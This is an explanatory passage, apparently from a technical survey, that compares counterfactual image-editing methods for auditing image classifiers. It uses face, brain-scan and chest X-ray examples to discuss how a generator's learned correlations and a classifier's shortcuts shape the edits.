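*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) uses no classifier. It starts with two collections of images, such as brain scans with and without tumours. An encoder turns each image into a latent code for StyleGAN2, a type of GAN. Another network splits the code into a *common* part, for what the two collections share, and a *salient* part, for what distinguishes them. An edit combines the common part of one image with the salient part of an image from the other collection.

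Two further networks help with the split by making predictions from the common part. One predicts which collection a scan came from, and the other predicts the salient part. The splitting network is trained to make both predictions fail.

He and Gori then ran a separately trained classifier on the edits. The table compares its flip rates with those for methods that use a classifier's gradient and for SDXL, a text-to-image diffusion model that He and Gori adapted to the task.

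| Method | Follows a classifier's gradient | Flip rate, adding a tumour | Flip rate, removing a tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Yes | 97.7% | 89.5% |
| DiME | Yes | 94.7% | 74.1% |
| FastDiME | Yes | 90.5% | 69.6% |
| SDXL | No | 73.1% | 82.4% |
| He and Gori | No | 95.3% | 91.4% |

Edits made without using the classifier flipped its answer about as often as edits designed to flip it. This is the clearest evidence that a high flip rate doesn't show that the classifier shaped an edit. If the generator can turn a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other, any reasonably accurate classifier will change its answer.

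He and Gori present independence from the classifier as an advantage, since their edits don't inherit its biases. This is useful for studying tumours, but someone auditing the classifier needs the edits to reveal those biases.

The method also moves correlated features into the edit by design. In the earlier example, 60% of old people and 10% of young people have grey hair. If hair colour stayed in the common part, a network could guess the collection correctly 75% of the time by answering "old" whenever the hair is grey. To prevent this, the splitting network has to put hair colour in the salient part, so an age edit changes it too. The split is imperfect in practice. For the brain scans, a simple classifier could still identify the collection from the common part 58% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

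### Training the generator on different photographs

A generator trained on the same photographs as the classifier learns the same correlations, so it is hard to tell which of the two caused a side change. One way to avoid this problem is to use a general-purpose generator such as Stable Diffusion.

Using a generator trained on a broad collection of photographs, such as Stable Diffusion, should help most with correlations peculiar to one dataset. In CelebA-HQ, for example, old people are mostly men, but a broadly trained generator is less likely to link old age with being male. It helps less with correlations that exist everywhere, such as the one between old age and grey hair, which appears in almost any large collection and which Stable Diffusion will therefore have learned too.

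In a small test, the LDCE paper compares edits made for the same face classifiers with a general-purpose Stable Diffusion model and with a version fine-tuned on CelebA-HQ, the classifiers' own dataset. With fine-tuning, the average number of changed attributes went from 2.57 to 2.68 for smile edits and from 2.38 to 2.29 for age edits, while the flip rates hardly changed. So fine-tuning made little difference to how many attributes changed, though it may have affected which ones. The fine-tuning technique, LoRA, adjusts a model only slightly, so a generator trained entirely on CelebA-HQ could differ more.

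Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *V-CECE* for using a frozen general-purpose generator, with no further training. They argue that training it on the classifier's data would transfer the data's biases to the edits and make the counterfactuals look better than they should. A frozen generator has biases too, but they say these stay the same across all experiments, so the comparison between classifiers is fair.

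This method gives the classifier very little influence over the pixels. One dataset shows road scenes where a car should either stop or move on. For a "stop" scene, the method finds a similar "move" scene and lists the objects to add, remove or replace to turn the first into the second. Stable Diffusion then makes these changes one at a time, redrawing only the region around each object, until the classifier changes its answer.

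With one way of ordering the changes, DenseNet, a conventional image classifier, needed an average of 5.23 changes and flipped its answer in 84.8% of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general AI model that can classify images, needed an average of 2.44 changes and flipped its answer in 98.1% of cases. In a survey, volunteers looking at DenseNet's edits thought the answer should have changed after 2.21 steps, while DenseNet took 5.22. Spanos and colleagues take this as a sign that DenseNet doesn't judge the scenes by the objects people would use.

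They may be right, but the comparison isn't as fair as a constant bias would make it. A classifier that needs more changes receives images that Stable Diffusion has redrawn more often. The volunteers judged 59.7% of DenseNet's final images visually correct, against 81.2% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. In one example, removing the car that blocked the road was enough for both people and Claude. DenseNet changed its answer only at the sixth step, after the generator had also removed the pavement and a building and left a halo. DenseNet may have responded to those flaws instead of to any object. The generator's weights are the same for both classifiers, but its effect on the images is not. (A Claude model also helped decide where to place new objects, which could have favoured the Claude classifiers.)

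Spanos and colleagues warn about a similar problem in other methods. If Stable Diffusion adds a blob that looks like a bus, a viewer may conclude that buses affect the classifier, when the classifier may only have reacted to the change in pixels. The warning applies to their own edits too, because asking for a bus by name specifies what the generator should draw but doesn't show which part of the drawing changed the classifier's answer.

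### Training the generator with the classifier

StylEx, from *Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021), takes nearly the opposite approach. It trains a StyleGAN2 generator together with the classifier it will explain. The generator learns to rebuild photographs so that the classifier gives nearly the same output for the rebuilt version as for the original. StylEx then changes the generator's internal style settings one at a time to find those that affect the classifier most.

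A generator trained independently of the classifier may lose small details that the classifier uses. If a classifier relies on a faint mark in the corner of an X-ray and the generator can't draw the mark, no edit will reveal that reliance. StylEx addresses this weakness by including the classifier in the generator's training, which encourages the generator to preserve such details.

Changing one setting at a time is like an insert test and has the same weakness, because one setting can change two correlated features. The approach also makes classifiers harder to compare, since each needs its own generator, as in Kumar and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment.

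### Removing a known correlation from the generator

An auditor who already suspects a particular correlation can try to remove it from the generator. Dance, Orbanz and colleagues describe a way to do this in *Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations* (2026), though they don't use it to explain a classifier. In their CelebA training set, blonde hair was over-represented among women. They trained a flow-matching model to transform the images of women so that the women's mix of hair colours matched that of the whole population, and did the same for men.

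The model, called a *deconfounding flow*, starts from real photographs instead of noise, so it mainly has to learn how to change hair. The correction was substantial but incomplete, as one measure of the distance from the desired collection fell from 0.066 to 0.032 for one sex and from 0.059 to 0.035 for the other.

A perfect correction would remove the generator's link between grey hair and age. With equal numbers of young and old people, 35% of all faces have grey hair, so the corrected generator would give grey hair to 35% of both smooth and wrinkled faces. For the young woman with brown hair, with the e^−2 distance penalty and a classifier that uses only wrinkles, 6.8% of both guided and unguided edits would have grey hair. With the original generator, 17% of guided edits and 1.5% of unguided edits had grey hair.

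The correction also makes grey hair better evidence about the classifier. With the corrected generator, about 50% of edits for the classifier that uses both wrinkles and hair would show grey hair. Someone who is 50% confident that the classifier uses hair should become 88% confident after seeing one edit with grey hair, compared with 81% for the original generator.

The method needs labels for the correlated feature, so it can't remove a correlation that nobody has thought of. It also requires every combination of features to occur in the data, and it gives rare combinations more weight. If only one bearded face in a thousand were female, that photograph would count about a thousand times, so the method is unsuitable for cases like beards on women in CelebA. Dance and colleagues stress that their images aren't counterfactual versions of particular people, so an auditor would have to train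 an editing generator on the corrected collection or adapt the method in some other way.

### Holding a confounder fixed

Instead of changing the generator, one can add another source of guidance. Fathi, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoDEx*, use a detector to keep a known confounder unchanged while a diffusion model edits a chest X-ray. *Confounder* is the paper's word for a shortcut such as a pacemaker. The method follows the gradient of

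λ_c · L_class + λ_d · L_det + λ_p · L_perc

The first term pushes the image towards the target class, the second keeps the detector's output the same, and the third keeps the image close to the original. The λs set their relative weights.

They tested this on two sets of X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection of more than 200,000 images. As in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the shortcut was an added black dot in one set and real medical devices in the other, but here both shortcuts were correlated with pleural effusion. The table includes the same shortcut score, SCLS, which is lower when the edit changes the shortcut less.

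| | Dot, no detector | Dot, with detector | Device, no detector | Device, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 90% | 100% | 97% | 89% |
| Detector's answer stays the same | 26% | 98% | 76% | 99% |
| SCLS | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

The detector works as intended, and Fathi and colleagues conclude that the edits now show the signs of disease correctly. The edits may be accurate pictures of pleural effusion, but those in the dot experiment are seriously misleading as explanations of the classifier.

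The classifier relied almost entirely on the dot. On real X-rays, it correctly classified 97% of ill patients with a dot but only 2.2% of those without one, and 100% of healthy patients without a dot but only 8% of those with one. Without the detector, the edits revealed this by adding or removing dots. With the detector, they left the dot alone and changed the lungs, so a doctor looking at them would conclude that the classifier relies on the lungs.

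The flip rate of 100% is also suspicious. Suppose an edit gives an ill patient healthy lungs and keeps the dot. The classifier calls only 8% of real X-rays like that healthy, so a realistic edit should rarely change its answer. The edits must have contained something that those real X-rays don't. They may have exaggerated the change to the lungs, added a pattern that fools the classifier, or altered the dot too slightly for the detector to notice. The paper mentions small changes throughout the images.

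DeCoDEx is better suited to correcting a classifier. For this purpose, the signs of disease can come from the generator, provided they are accurate. When Fathi and colleagues added 200 DeCoDEx edits to the training data in the dot experiment, accuracy rose from 8% to 53.1% for healthy patients with a dot, and from 2.2% to 12.1% for ill patients without one. Adding edits made without the detector gave 16.6% and 0%. But with real devices, the gains for the same two groups were only about one percentage point.

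The method could also help an audit if the auditor ran it with and without the detector. If the edit needed much stronger guidance when the dot was held fixed, this would suggest that the classifier relied on the dot. Showing only the results with the detector hides that evidence.

### Smoothing the classifier's gradient

Bender's smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE) changes the guidance in a different way, by searching on a smoothed copy of the classifier. Bender and colleagues train a second network to reproduce the classifier's outputs on altered images, including adversarial examples and blends of two photographs, and give it activation functions that change gradually. They use a second network because smoothing the classifier directly, by averaging its gradient over nearby images, would take far too long. The search follows the second network's gradient but stops only when the original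 classifier's prediction changes.

Smoothing addresses the classifier's quirks but not the correlations the generator has learned. Like any surrogate, the smoothed copy may even give hair some weight when the original classifier gives it none.

SCE's other main feature is more useful for separating the classifier's influence from the generator's. After finding one edit, SCE looks for another and blocks changes similar to the first. In the paper's illustration, a classifier responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background. The first edit removes the bow tie, so the second has to leave it in place and removes the hat instead. Other methods mostly rely on random noise to produce different edits, so they may keep finding the same one.

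Suppose an age edit adds wrinkles and grey hair. If SCE blocks both and can't find another edit that flips the classifier, at least one of them was probably important, but the auditor doesn't know which. Blocking only the hair would be more informative, since adding wrinkles would still flip a classifier that uses only wrinkles.

### Moving along separate directions

In *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, Bender and Morik (2026) choose a feature before making the edit. Their method, DiDAE, uses a frozen encoder such as CLIP to turn a photograph into a vector z, then moves z along one of a set of perpendicular directions, each of which ideally represents a single feature. A diffusion model turns the new vector back into an image.

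To explain a particular classifier, DiDAE first approximates it with a linear one that has weights w. For a direction v_k, it then adds the following to z:

δ = −2 · (wᵀz / wᵀv_k) · v_k

This exactly reverses the linear classifier's score. The more weight the classifier gives to a direction, the shorter the step. Suppose the score is −1, for "young", and the weights are 1 for wrinkles and 0.05 for grey hair. DiDAE can reverse the score by adding 2 units of wrinkles or 40 units of grey hair. The hair edit may well look more dramatic, although the classifier hardly uses hair. Readers therefore need to see the length of each step alongside the image. A step of 40 units would also take z far outside anything the diffusion model has learned to draw.

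Whether the directions separate the features depends on how DiDAE finds them. If the features are labelled, it rotates the directions to match the labels. Otherwise, it uses the directions in which z varies most. In the Gaussian example, where wrinkles and grey hair have a correlation of 0.6, the direction of greatest variation is (1, 1). An edit along it would add one unit of grey hair for each unit of wrinkles, which is more than the 0.6 units that the generator's prior adds alone. Bender and Morik acknowledge that the directions of greatest variation needn't correspond to meaningful concepts.

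Even a perfect direction for wrinkles may produce an edit that changes other features. The diffusion model has learned to generate faces from vectors in which wrinkles and grey hair usually occur together, so given a vector for wrinkles and brown hair, it may still make the hair somewhat grey. The finished images need to be checked for such changes.

The paper compares the methods on the pictures of squares with the background shortcut. The first column of figures is the share of all edits that flip both the target classifier and a surrogate. Unlike the non-adversarial rate, this share includes failed edits in the total. The next column shows how much of the gap between the classifier's original accuracy and 100% closed after retraining with the edits.

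| Method | Flips both networks | Accuracy gap closed | Edits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 6.0% | 0.0% | 0.02 |
| ACE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.02 |
| FastDiME | 6.5% | 8.8% | 2.95 |
| SCE | 36.0% | 88.8% | 0.02 |
| DiDAE, directions from labels | 17.5% | 82.6% | 64 |
| DiDAE, directions without labels | 17.5% | 75.7% | 64 |

SCE does best on both measures of quality, but DiDAE comes fairly close on the second and is about 3,000 times as fast. The second measure is more convincing, because edits that don't expose the shortcut can't do much to correct it. The first may favour SCE, because SCE follows the gradient of one copy of the classifier and its edits then have to flip another copy.

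The squares are also an unusually easy case for DiDAE, because its encoder for this dataset had learned to predict the four quantities that determine each picture: the square's horizontal position, its vertical position, its brightness and the brightness of the background. Nobody has a comparable list for faces, where the paper uses CLIP.

### Doing without a generator

Editing without a generator is the surest way to keep a generator's correlations out of the edit. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* does this by following the classifier's gradient directly, but the method needs an adversarially robust classifier to avoid noise patterns. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (LDCE) also reports that the method's edits often contained artefacts, some of which looked like pasted-in pieces of other images.

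Kelly and colleagues shift pixels in a healthy image towards those of a diseased one. They take the diseased values from the classifier's explanation of the diseased image, meaning the part that accounts for the classifier's answer. For example, if a healthy pixel has a brightness of 0.3 and the diseased one 0.8, moving it 40% of the way gives 0.5. They tested the method on 560 brain scans and 277 images of skin.

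The resulting images may not look like anything a doctor would see, and Kelly and colleagues argue that an audit doesn't need them to. An auditor wants to know what changes the classifier's output, and a realistic image can hide that if a generator has filled in the rest. Bender and colleagues prefer faithful edits to good-looking ones for the same reason.

The usual objection is that the classifier may never receive such images in practice. A patch with an unnatural edge could change the classifier's output even if the same brightness inside a real lesion would not, so the objection is stronger for such a patch than for a wrinkled face with brown hair.

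Even without a generator, the edit depends on more than the classifier. Someone still has to choose which part of the image may change, which diseased image supplies the values, and how to measure the distance between the original and the edit. Suppose the diseased scan comes from a machine that produces brighter pictures. Shifting a healthy scan towards it adds brightness as well as signs of disease, and the classifier may respond to either. Repeating the edit using a healthy scan from the same machine would help show which. If that scan's values also flip the answer, the signs of disease weren't needed. These choices are visible and easy to vary, whereas changing what a diffusion model has learned usually means training another one.
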